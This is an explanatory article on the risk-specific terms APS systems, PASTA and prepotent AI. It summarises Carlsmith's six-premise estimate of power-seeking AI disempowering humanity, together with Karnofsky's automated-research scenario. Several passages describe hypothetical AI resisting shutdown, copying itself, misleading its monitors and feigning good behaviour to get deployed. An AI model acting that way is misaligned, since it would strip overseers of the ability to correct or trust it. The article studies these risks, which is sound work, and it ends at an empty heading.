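# APS systems, PASTA and prepotent AI: naming dangerous AI by its risk-relevant features

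## The older names for advanced AI and why some researchers wanted others

APS systems, PASTA and prepotent AI are names for hypothetical artificial intelligence powerful enough to put humanity's future at risk. Researchers worried about that risk coined all three. Prepotent AI came first, in a June 2020 report by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, introduced APS (Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware) systems in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021. Later that year Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, added PASTA, the Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement.

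APS systems, PASTA and prepotent AI are risk-specific terms. They identify AI systems by features that affect the risk of catastrophe, regardless of the systems' general intelligence. Older names such as superintelligence and artificial general intelligence compare machines with human minds. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe helps explain why some researchers wanted different names.

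### The argument behind the names

Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and, arguably, a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control of what happens. Carlsmith's argument relies on the second outcome. Critch and Krueger consider only extinction, for the practical reason that it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees it matters.

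Only some AI failures count as misalignment. Carlsmith reserves the word for unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a stock isn't misaligned, since its objective was fine. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, rather than giving a poor presentation. Other writers apply the word to goals instead of behaviour, as the philosopher David Thorstad notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Under either definition, a system can easily be slightly misaligned. Thorstad's example is a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

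Misalignment alone doesn't threaten everyone. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power only to town A during certain storms. This harms town B, but the harm is limited by the power the system already has, and people can notice and correct it. If the system instead hacks into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resists when engineers try to take it off the grid, it is engaging in misaligned power-seeking. This means that it gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. Carlsmith says that nuclear contamination is also hard to clean up, but it does not actively resist removal.

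The usual explanation for why a grid controller would want power is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful. Nick Bostrom gave the claim its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), building on papers by Stephen Omohundro. Survival helps with almost any goal because an agent can keep working on its goal only while it exists. It also helps for the agent to protect its goal from being altered, since it will then keep pursuing it. Bostrom inferred from this usefulness that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such things, whatever their final goals.

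Carlsmith's version is more conditional. It covers only APS systems whose misaligned behaviour already involves strategic planning towards a problematic objective, and he treats it as an empirical claim that could turn out false. As a small illustration, he cites an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded hiders for staying unseen and seekers for seeing them. It didn't reward either team for touching the movable blocks and ramps, yet both learned strategies that depended on controlling them. This was a toy environment, and Carlsmith grants that it is unclear how much planning was involved.

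The argument is weakest where it moves from saying that power is useful to saying that agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because doing so would conflict with his other goals. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes an intermediate position. It formalises the thesis in decision theory and finds some truth in it, but often little predictive value, because an observer who doesn't know what an agent wants frequently can't rank its options by how much power they carry. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute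 power.

Regardless of that dispute, the argument requires a system that is able to take power and whose plans involve power. It does not require general intelligence or unrelated abilities such as writing poetry.

### Superintelligence, HLMI, AGI and transformative AI

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. He left open what it would run on (one computer, a network of them, cultured brain tissue) and whether it would have experiences. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a similar definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

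Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence are demanding because they require it to far outperform humans in "practically every" field or "virtually all" domains. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom excluded them, partly because they are not intellects and partly because a single human brain outperforms them in many fields. For example, he observed that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". For the same reason, a machine that outdid every laboratory on Earth at research but was very poor at conversation and much else would not be a superintelligence, though it might still be something to worry about.

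The term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from surveys of experts, which need a threshold that respondents can date. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They set the threshold at the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The full question, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reprints, included instructions to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

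Vincent Müller and Bostrom used a less demanding definition of HLMI in their 2014 survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (reposted in 2025). They asked about machines that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Such machines would only have to match a typical human in most professions, rather than outperform the whole workforce at every task.

Small changes in wording can shift these forecasts by decades. In the 2017 survey, the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. When the question was about full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply, the forecast reached 50% only at 122 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey of 2,778 researchers, reported 2047 and 2116 for the same two milestones. If machines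 could do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why automating every occupation would take another seven decades. Carlsmith calls the 2017 answers "notably inconsistent" and puts little weight on the exact numbers.

The surveys used the same label to ask about danger. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and say how good or bad it would be for humanity in the long run. The median answer in the first survey put 5% on an outcome as bad as human extinction. That estimate is for a machine defined by what it can do more cheaply than a worker, and the definition doesn't specify whether the machine has objectives or whether anyone could switch it off.

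Artificial general intelligence, AGI, needs only a sentence here: people use it in several senses for AI with broadly human-level ability.

The term "transformative AI" was an early attempt to avoid comparisons with human minds. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written as Open Philanthropy was preparing to make AI risk a priority, Karnofsky sought a category based on AI's impact. He roughly defined transformative AI as any AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed definition gives three ways to qualify. AI systems might be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. They might be able to do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost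 of employing people. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself drive the transition.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than superintelligence, AGI or HLMI. Anything that met one of those standards would probably be transformative, but a system could also be transformative because of its abilities in a few domains, even if it lacked many human abilities. He had a forecasting reason for the looser term as well as a moral one. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, partly because he saw many routes to it, some of which would not require replicating most of what a human brain does. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* distinguishes the term, which refers to an AI's effects, from superintelligence and AGI, which refer to its capabilities.

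### What the coiners disliked

Objections to the older names predate the terms APS, PASTA and prepotent AI. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone objected that "human-level AI", HLMI and AGI all imply that most concern should go to systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. They also criticized the alternative, "transformative AI". Their abstract *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* calls the term "poorly defined and often used ambiguously", since some writers used it to mean change on the scale of electricity and others change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

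Critch and Krueger criticize the concept of superintelligence because a system could pose a significant existential risk without all the competences in Bostrom's definition. They compare such a system to a virus, which can kill a large organism without being more intelligent than it in any natural sense, because the virus only has to solve the narrow problem of getting past the immune system. They would therefore start from particular sets of capabilities, which they call "minimum viable existential risks", such as the ability to replicate too fast for anyone to intervene. They grant that the concept of superintelligence simplifies some arguments, because a superintelligence seems physically possible and would plausibly be enough to threaten human survival.

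Critch and Krueger had a second objection to the older vocabulary. Bostrom's case that humans could not stop a superintelligence relies on instrumental convergence, which seems to presuppose that the AI approximates a rational agent, and they wanted to rely less on that assumption. Carlsmith also found the older vocabulary unsuitable, but he included planning in his definition because he thinks the argument from power-seeking is strongest with it.

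Carlsmith discusses the older names mostly in footnotes. "AGI", he writes, can stand for human-level AI, for a human-like ability to learn, or for a certain method of building systems, and sometimes it means little more than "you know, the big AI thing". He also thinks the usual contrast between AGI and "narrow AI" conflates the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. AI that disempowered everyone would certainly be "transformative AI", but he is trying to forecast that transformation, so he can't also use it as his starting point.

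Karnofsky wrote that he talked about PASTA partly to try to get rid of "unnecessary baggage" in the debate over AGI, and that something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this the most important century in history. He didn't list the baggage, but it probably included questions he had set aside in his 2016 essay, such as whether an AI system would have human-like consciousness and emotions.

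Researchers are less dissatisfied with the older names than the number of new coinages might suggest. None of these writers holds that a superintelligence would be safe, and Carlsmith says that if he wanted a more precise threshold, he would pick something very like the HLMI of the Grace survey. He doesn't require that threshold because the threats he describes could arise sooner, though he acknowledges that a lower bar includes systems that may not be very threatening. The disagreement is about when to start worrying, and there the case against the older names is good, because if a system can be dangerous without being general, a definition that requires generality will miss it.

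The replacement terms, however, are defined in different ways. Carlsmith defines APS systems by their properties, Karnofsky defines PASTA by the work it would automate, and Critch and Krueger define prepotent AI by what its deployment would do to humanity's position. A system could meet one definition without meeting the others, so thinking one kind of system unlikely gives a forecaster little reason to think the same of the others. Machines that copied themselves across the planet faster than anyone could contain them, without making any plans, could be prepotent but would not be APS systems. Automated research that transformed science while people kept a working off switch could be PASTA without being prepotent.

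It is unclear whether the terms "APS systems", "PASTA" and "prepotent AI" clarified the debate about catastrophe or fragmented it. If each term specifies a premise that "AGI" left vague, people who disagree about the danger are more likely to find out which premise they disagree on. Otherwise, the terms just add three more labels to the four already in use.

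## APS systems: danger defined by three properties of the system

Carlsmith defines APS systems as part of the first premise of an argument he uses to estimate the chance that AI systems with bad objectives will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His estimate covers only APS systems, which have all three of these properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

The three properties describe a system that is good at things that bring power and could work out when power would be useful to it. A system can have all three without being dangerous, misaligned or power-seeking, and it could do exactly what its designers want for as long as it runs. Carlsmith leaves the question of whether it would seek power to the later premises.

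### Advanced capability

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world" to whoever does them very well. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and business, military or political strategy. A system doesn't need to excel at all of these, so it could qualify through hacking and persuasion while being bad at physics. It could also consist of many smaller programs working together, as long as the combination more or less fully automates the tasks. A program that only helps a human chemist work faster would not qualify, however large the speedup.

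This condition excludes systems that couldn't gain power even if they sought it, such as a spam filter. Carlsmith wants to identify systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously. He considers them in aggregate, so no single system has to be able to disempower humanity alone. It also matters whether a system seeks power using the abilities that meet the condition. He gives the example of a great hacker who writes badly and tries to gain power through journalism, which wouldn't be very frightening.

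Carlsmith deliberately set a low capability threshold. In a footnote he describes this as erring towards a condition that is "necessary" for danger over one that is "sufficient". Every dangerous system meets a necessary condition, but many harmless ones may meet it too. Only dangerous systems meet a sufficient condition. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is closer to being sufficient (at least if the machine's objectives are bad), but it leaves out weaker machines that might also be dangerous. Carlsmith had never heard of a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient, and he doubted that one exists.

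He doesn't defend the doubt at length, but his remarks on power suggest a reason for it. How much power a skill brings depends on the surroundings, which can change dramatically. The best hacker in the world has more power when software runs the factories, and less once the defenders have equally good tools. The same level of skill could therefore be dangerous in one decade and unremarkable in another. This is slightly awkward for Carlsmith too, because the phrase "today's world" ties his definition to 2021, and he then uses it to forecast events up to 2070. He accepts the imprecision and invites readers who dislike it to substitute their own threshold.

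The low bar for counting as APS makes it more likely that people will be able to build such a system by 2070. But it also means that more of the systems in the category will be weak, so the later premises, about what such systems would do to the world, should get lower credences. Anyone who takes the first premise's probability from Carlsmith and bases the later ones on their fears about superintelligence will get too high an overall probability.

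### Agentic planning

An agentic planner uses models of the world to make plans, and carries them out to achieve objectives. Carlsmith thinks this is close to what people mean by "agency", but he prefers to talk about planning because people use words like "trying" so loosely. For example, someone might say that a microwave is trying to warm your food, but not that it is planning to.

Carlsmith's standard case is the kind of human thinking involved in working out how to get from New York to San Francisco and then going, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. The person has some model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and uses it to choose actions whose outcomes score well on certain criteria, which are the person's objectives. Pulling your hand off a hot stove is a reflex instead, though Carlsmith warns that the distinction quickly becomes unclear,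 since all complex thinking consists of simple steps if you look closely enough.

People dispute whether even humans really think this way. Carlsmith tries to avoid the dispute by requiring only that a system do something close enough to this, at some level of abstraction, to justify the same predictions. If assuming that a system has a world model and objectives lets you predict its behaviour, it doesn't matter what algorithm produces that behaviour.

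Instrumental convergence, as Carlsmith uses the term, depends on this kind of planning. A system must have an objective, consider ways of reaching it, and find that some of them involve gaining power. Carlsmith names confusion about abstractions like these as one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead.

Because he was writing in 2021, most of his test cases are game-playing programs. He counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game (chess, Go, shogi or an Atari game) and uses it to plan its moves, as an agentic planner, along with its relatives AlphaGo and AlphaZero and, as far as he could tell, various self-driving cars. He excludes thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires and balls rolling downhill. A forest fire has no model of the forest and chooses nothing, though many proposed definitions of agency would make it an agent because it brings about the same kind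 of outcome fairly reliably in many different conditions.

Carlsmith leaves other cases open. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, uses complicated, flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he isn't sure that it comes close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its actions. A language model like GPT-3 might or might not do some planning while it produces text, and people can't tell just from the text. This uncertainty seems slightly at odds with his predictive standard. AlphaStar's strategies already support many predictions, so if only prediction matters, it is hard to see what remains open. Perhaps he has in mind predictions about unfamiliar situations, where a system that plans would adapt and one that relies on learned habits would not.

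A model can write a plan without planning in Carlsmith's sense. If someone prompts a GPT-3-like model with "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan:", it may produce a very good plan, but it didn't choose that output to advance an objective, and it won't carry the plan out. The same model could still be part of an agentic planner, as Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive shows. One program proposes plans for the company, another predicts what each plan would do to long-term earnings, and a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call it legal and ethical. A fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks and hands them to further programs. None of these programs aims to raise the company's earnings within the law, but the combined system does, and it can be an APS system.

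Carlsmith also lists what he does not assume about agentic planners:

- They need not maximise expected utility, meaning that they don't have to behave as if they gave every possible outcome a score, weighted the scores by probability and picked the action with the highest total. They also don't need an explicit mathematical objective written down somewhere inside them.
- Their objectives don't have to be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances.
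- They don't have to plan all the time. A system that plans only after someone gives it a task, and has no other objectives between tasks, still counts.
- They can be made of many interacting parts that do no agentic planning of their own, like the automated chief executive.
- They don't have to modify themselves or keep learning once they are in use.
- They don't need any particular way of acting on the world. A system that can only answer questions could qualify, as could one whose plans are only about how to divide up its own computing effort.
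- It may not be easy to tell that they are planning.

Much of this list responds to critics of older arguments about AI risk, which often featured a single machine that rewrote its own code and maximised one fixed quantity. Finding that machine implausible is not by itself a reason to reject the idea of APS systems. But Carlsmith later treats some of the assumptions he leaves out of the definition as factors that affect the risk. A system will pretend to be well behaved in order to get deployed only if its objectives concern what happens after deployment. He also gives short time horizons as one reason why misaligned APS systems might do limited damage. A question-answering system that plans only its next answer can meet the definition, but it is very different from the systems that cause the worst scenarios.

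### Strategic awareness

An agentic planner has strategic awareness if its models are broad and well informed enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would happen if it gained or kept power over people and the real-world environment. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given setting, such as money, computing hardware or influence.

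Carlsmith's rough test of strategic awareness uses two questions that a system might ask about itself: what would follow if it got more computing power, and what would follow if it tried to keep people from switching it off. A strategically aware planner has models that would let it answer these about as well as a human can, and it uses the same models to make its plans. Awareness comes in degrees, so the test won't always give a clear result.

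AlphaGo clearly lacks strategic awareness. It plans very well, but it models only the Go board, not the people who could switch it off. MuZero lacks strategic awareness for the same reason, since it models only games. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too, though he says he hadn't investigated. As he understood them, they combined route planning on a fairly limited map with short-term predictions of what other road users would do, and neither would help a car work out the consequences of having more computing power.

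A language model that has learned from a huge amount of text might be able to describe in detail what would follow if an AI system resisted shutdown. This knowledge about power doesn't by itself make the model strategically aware, because the knowledge has to feed into plans that the system makes for objectives of its own. A program that only plans, or only understands power, is not an APS system. The concern is with systems that do both, so in Carlsmith's account it matters a lot how people connect their programs together.

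### Why he isolates power-seeking

Carlsmith's estimate covers only misaligned power-seeking. It leaves out most of the enormous harm that AI could do without seeking power, including cases where AI gives too much power to the wrong people and cases where misaligned systems cause a catastrophe in some other way.

His reason is that a system like the faulty grid controller, which isn't trying to keep its power, by hypothesis won't resist when people try to stop it. Its failure could end in existential catastrophe only if humanity failed to notice, contain or correct it for a very long time, and Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why that would happen. A system that is trying to keep its power has a motive to defeat each attempt to correct it. It might copy itself elsewhere or mislead the people who monitor it. It might also behave well for years because an open attempt at power isn't yet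 worth the risk of detection.

Even then, seeking power in an unintended way isn't necessarily very dangerous. Carlsmith borrows the researcher Ben Garfinkel's example of a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise does what people tell it to. The robot has taken control of someone it shouldn't have, but a human can order it to let go.

The claim about correction seems right, but it overlooks a possibility that Carlsmith partly acknowledges. In another footnote he says that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (hypothetical tiny machines that consume everything as they copy themselves) are a closer comparison than nuclear contamination because they are optimised for replicating themselves, though they still lack the agency and intelligence he is concerned with. But a pathogen can escape containment without planning, and so might an AI system that is neither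 strategic nor a planner, which is why Critch and Krueger make the comparison with a virus. Carlsmith doesn't deny this. He thinks power-seeking is the most salient route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe, and he built his definition for it.

### The argument in six premises

Carlsmith uses the term "APS systems" for the same kind of system throughout, as his argument moves from technology to economics to politics. Each premise is about what happens by 2070, and he assigns each credence on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. The last column gives the product of the credences up to and including each row.

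| Premise | Credence (2021) | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
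| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, say over $1 trillion of damage in total. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

He had only just coined the term "APS system", so for the first premise he had to rely on forecasts of other things. His colleague Ajeya Cotra's model gave a probability of more than 65% for transformative AI by 2070. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median forecast was 54% for parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040. He also considered surveys about HLMI, though he didn't trust them much. His own 65% is a judgement informed by these sources, and he thought anything under about 10% would be "weirdly confident". His estimate for APS systems therefore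 came largely from forecasts that used the terms "APS" was meant to improve on. This isn't a serious flaw, since he thought an APS system could fall short of HLMI, but the more precise definition didn't make the estimate more precise.

The second premise requires a reason to expect people to build systems with planning and awareness, because they might automate research and strategy with systems that have neither. Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If customers want tables and the only affordable tables are flammable, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if everyone would prefer fireproof ones. Similarly, developers might build APS systems because planning is useful, because the cheapest training methods produce it, or because it emerges unplanned in sophisticated systems. He puts most weight on usefulness. Running a company or a programme of experiments seems to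 involve choosing actions for their consequences in a complicated world, and a system that can't do that will be of limited help.

He is still wary of this reasoning. People have often claimed that a machine will need some ability because humans use it for the same task, and he thinks the record of such claims is "quite poor". The self-driving cars of 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though one might have expected them to need it. Specialised systems might likewise handle most valuable work without amounting to an APS system, which he says would be a substantial source of comfort. The clearest benefit of the definition is probably that someone who expects very capable AI and isn't worried can say that they reject premise 2, which makes it fairly clear what evidence would bear on the disagreement.

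The third premise concerns alignment, and Carlsmith separates two standards. A fully aligned system would never misbehave because of its objectives, whatever information it received in any physically possible situation. (He excludes direct tampering with the system's insides, just as a soldier's loyalty need not survive arbitrary brain surgery.) A practically aligned system only has to behave well on the inputs it will actually receive. He thinks the full standard would be very hard to meet, at least with methods like current machine learning, where developers select systems for measured performance and don't directly control or understand their objectives. The premise needs only the practical standard, applied to power-seeking, and he finds the difficulty of meeting that much harder to judge. Training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might help a lot. Ordinary testing should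 reveal many problems before release, unless the system is hiding them, which would take a fairly specific set of motives. However, developers of a very profitable system might be tempted to overrate their control of it, and competition could push some of them to deploy it despite their doubts. He gave the premise a probability of 40%.

The trillion dollars in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than Carlsmith's figure of $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster. He expects smaller failures to come first as warnings, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid mistakes this large. He still gives the premise a 65% probability, because by this stage he is assuming that dangerous systems are both easier to build than safe ones and attractive to use, and he is pessimistic about international coordination. He thinks the least responsible actors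 would use them anyway, and others would feel pressure to follow.

Premise 5 requires far more than an expensive disaster. Carlsmith points out that people sometimes pull back from a technology. Nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to build less nuclear power (probably less than they should have, in his view), and societies have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. A frightening AI failure could lead to recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on some systems. That response might come too late if AI capabilities were improving very rapidly. It might also fail if the safe systems were more expensive or less capable than the risky ones, because anyone who was cautious would be at a disadvantage. He calls the prospects at this point "dire", but puts the chance of full disempowerment at only 40%.

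The last premise isn't quite trivial, because losing control to intelligent systems might not be so bad if they tended to arrive at good values on their own. Carlsmith doubts that they would. A program built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. He also doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule over the machines they make, some of which might deserve moral concern. He says that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but that humanity should choose to do so knowingly and not be forced into it.

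### How much the 5% can bear

Multiplying the credences gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. They can be multiplied because each is conditional on the earlier premises. The 40% for premise 5, for instance, is Carlsmith's credence in full disempowerment given that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and his unconditional credence would be far lower. Imagining that world takes some effort, and people who don't manage it will assign credences to the later premises that are too low.

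The number of premises may also bias the result. If people are reluctant to say 95% about anything, each extra premise lowers the total, whatever the subject. Carlsmith checked for this by redoing the argument with three premises: that APS systems become feasible (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (35%), and that the unsafe ones go on to cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. He concedes that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

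When he used low and high estimates for the six premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also regards the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, a system that isn't APS might seek power, or someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, with no strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

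In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which credences had changed. Modest changes to the credences can produce a large change in the total. If the two lowest, for premises 3 and 5, went from 40% to 57% and everything else stayed the same, the product would double to just over 10%. Modest differences between people's credences can likewise produce large disagreements about the total. Rohin Shah, reviewing the argument in the Alignment Newsletter, chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he then moved to about 4%.

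### What Carlsmith did with the term afterwards

Carlsmith has made little use of the label "APS systems" in his later summaries of the problem, though he has kept most of the idea. In 2023 he announced a version of the report less than half as long, written for a collection later published as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). In the part of the shorter version's conclusion that he quotes in the announcement, he writes of "powerful AI agents" and doesn't mention APS systems. He also says that he expects to see such agents within his lifetime, and puts the risk of living to see humanity permanently disempowered at more than 10%.

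The acronym is also gone from the premises. Thorstad, a critic of the argument who co-edited the collection, reproduces all six from the 2025 chapter, where they refer to "relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems". Carlsmith had already used this phrase in the abstract of the 2021 report, presumably for readers who hadn't reached the definition yet. It is easier to understand than "APS systems", but it omits strategic awareness, and "relevantly" doesn't specify how powerful a system has to be. Someone who knows only the shorter wording could think that AlphaGo's successors might qualify if they became powerful enough, but the full definition excludes any system that models only the game board.

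In February 2025 Carlsmith began a series of essays with an introduction called *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. There he returned to an older word, describing the dominant actors in the scenario he wants to avoid as "superintelligent AI agents". The first essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, is about "full-blown superintelligences". Solving the problem, as Carlsmith defines it there, requires building such agents and becoming able to get their main benefits safely, without losing control.

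Both projects use the word "agents", but they call for different thresholds, which explains why he had needed the concept of superintelligence so little in 2021. Someone warning about a danger wants a low threshold, so that the description covers every dangerous system. Someone claiming to have a solution has to show that it works in the hardest case, not only on the weakest APS systems.

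## PASTA: importance defined by the work that is automated

In a 2021 series of blog posts, Karnofsky argued that this century could be the most important in history. He needed to describe a kind of AI that would be enough to make it so, and he defined it by the work it would take over from people. PASTA, the Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, is AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology.

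Karnofsky focused on science because he thinks a shortage of human minds limits how fast technology advances. Computers already help with research, but people still have to do parts of it, and the number of people grows slowly. PASTA would remove that limit by automating those parts.

### What counts as PASTA

PASTA can be one system or many. Karnofsky imagines developers training some systems to write papers and others to critique blueprints or manufacturing processes, then adding "manager" systems to hand out the work and "judge" systems to check whether a paper is original or contains errors. Each system might have its own customers and revenue. At some point the systems together could do everything in science and technology that used to require a person, even if none could do it alone. Karnofsky doesn't expect anyone to build PASTA in a single deliberate project. Unlike the programs that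 make up an APS system, the systems in PASTA don't need to work towards a shared objective.

Karnofsky also meant PASTA to be narrower than AGI. A set of systems that did all of science but couldn't run a restaurant or comfort a patient would still qualify. In practice, though, it might be impossible to automate all of research without also automating most other jobs.

Finally, unlike Carlsmith's definition, this one has no condition about planning or goals. It covers any system that can do the work, whether the system has dangerous goals, has no goals or is perfectly obedient.

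### Where the danger comes from

Karnofsky's argument that PASTA could lead to catastrophe also depends on claims about how developers would train such systems. He first imagines an AI that plays a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves include downloading papers, adding notes to a file and designing experiments. A panel of human judges rates how much the moves speed up science, and training makes the AI more likely to choose highly rated moves. He calls this wildly impractical and expects developers to find cheaper methods, but he thinks the real process would also work by trial and error.

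Trial and error selects for results, and developers may know very little about how the system gets them. Karnofsky's example is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Nobody can look inside it and find a rule like "Try not to lose my queen", only a huge set of numbers. A PASTA system could therefore pick up objectives that its designers never intended and can't see. It might pursue science so single-mindedly that it tries to fill the galaxy with settlements devoted to research. If developers had trained it mainly to make money, it might simply seek resources. Or it might learn that gaining control of more electricity brings good ratings, and start to aim for electricity itself. The designers might not notice the unintended objective until the system was powerful. Karnofsky compares this to human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced many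 people who care more about status or enjoyment.

Systems with objectives like these might deceive people and try to defeat them. Karnofsky qualifies almost every step here with "perhaps", and refers readers to other work, including Carlsmith's report, for the case that AI would have goals of its own. PASTA therefore isn't an independent argument for misalignment, but it does give a reason to expect that misaligned systems would soon have access to very powerful technology. It also covers a danger that Carlsmith's estimate leaves out, which is that people could use an obedient PASTA system to develop bioweapons or robot armies for their own purposes.

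### The feedback loop

Karnofsky bases his case for a sudden acceleration on a loop in which more ideas lead to more AI systems doing research, which then produce more ideas, some of them better or cheaper ways of making AI. Unlike human scientists, AI systems can make copies of themselves, including temporary ones, and run at different speeds. He thinks they might also edit themselves to become much more intelligent, but he doesn't rely on this. He thinks explosive progress could happen even if they were only as good as people at making more PASTA systems.

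Such a loop doesn't necessarily accelerate. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959 that saved researchers trips to the library. Xerox's own staff could presumably work a little faster on the next photocopier, which was technically a feedback loop, but it fizzled out almost at once. Progress driven by AI researchers could also fizzle out if the first generation doubled the performance of the next, which then managed only a 1.5-fold improvement, and so on. For fast progress to continue, each doubling of research inputs has to produce at least a doubling of output.

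A little algebra shows why a doubling is the dividing line. Suppose that the number of computers is fixed, so that the only way to get more AI researchers is to write more efficient software. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Then each doubling of that total takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before it:

- If *r* is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 17 and 24 months. Progress slows down.
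- If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. This is ordinary exponential growth.
- If *r* is 1.5, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months. On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into less than three and a half years, so something outside the model would have to stop the process before then.

*Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the conventional way to test which case applies. Researchers check whether the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the research inputs used to improve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that estimates for various kinds of software generally show quality more than doubling when research inputs double, and they think there is a roughly even chance that a loop driven by software alone would accelerate.

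### The 2021 forecasts

Karnofsky put the chance of something close enough to PASTA to count as transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He thought such AI was more or less inevitable if society and computing kept advancing. Human brains are numerous and don't seem to need rare materials, so it should be possible to replicate what matters about them.

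A trend that would give a date was harder to find. He rejected the obvious one, how impressive AI systems are, because AI doesn't gain abilities in the same order as people. Programs beat the best human chess players long before any program could reliably tell a dog from a cat. He had also often heard researchers disagree about whether a result was huge or minor. He preferred to extrapolate underlying quantities, such as the size and cost of AI models, much as someone can use a thermometer to predict boiling before any bubbles appear. The forecast he found most informative was Ajeya Cotra's model, which Carlsmith also used.

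His numbers are also close to those from the 2017 survey of AI researchers, which gave HLMI roughly a 20% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. HLMI would qualify as PASTA, but PASTA needs fewer abilities, so it could arrive earlier than HLMI but not later. However, the survey's median date for machines that could do AI research was about 2104, more than forty years after its median for HLMI, even though HLMI could do AI research by definition. Karnofsky concluded from such inconsistencies that the respondents hadn't thought very hard. The problem is worse for PASTA than for most uses of the survey, because AI research drives the feedback loop.

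### Why the word "all" matters

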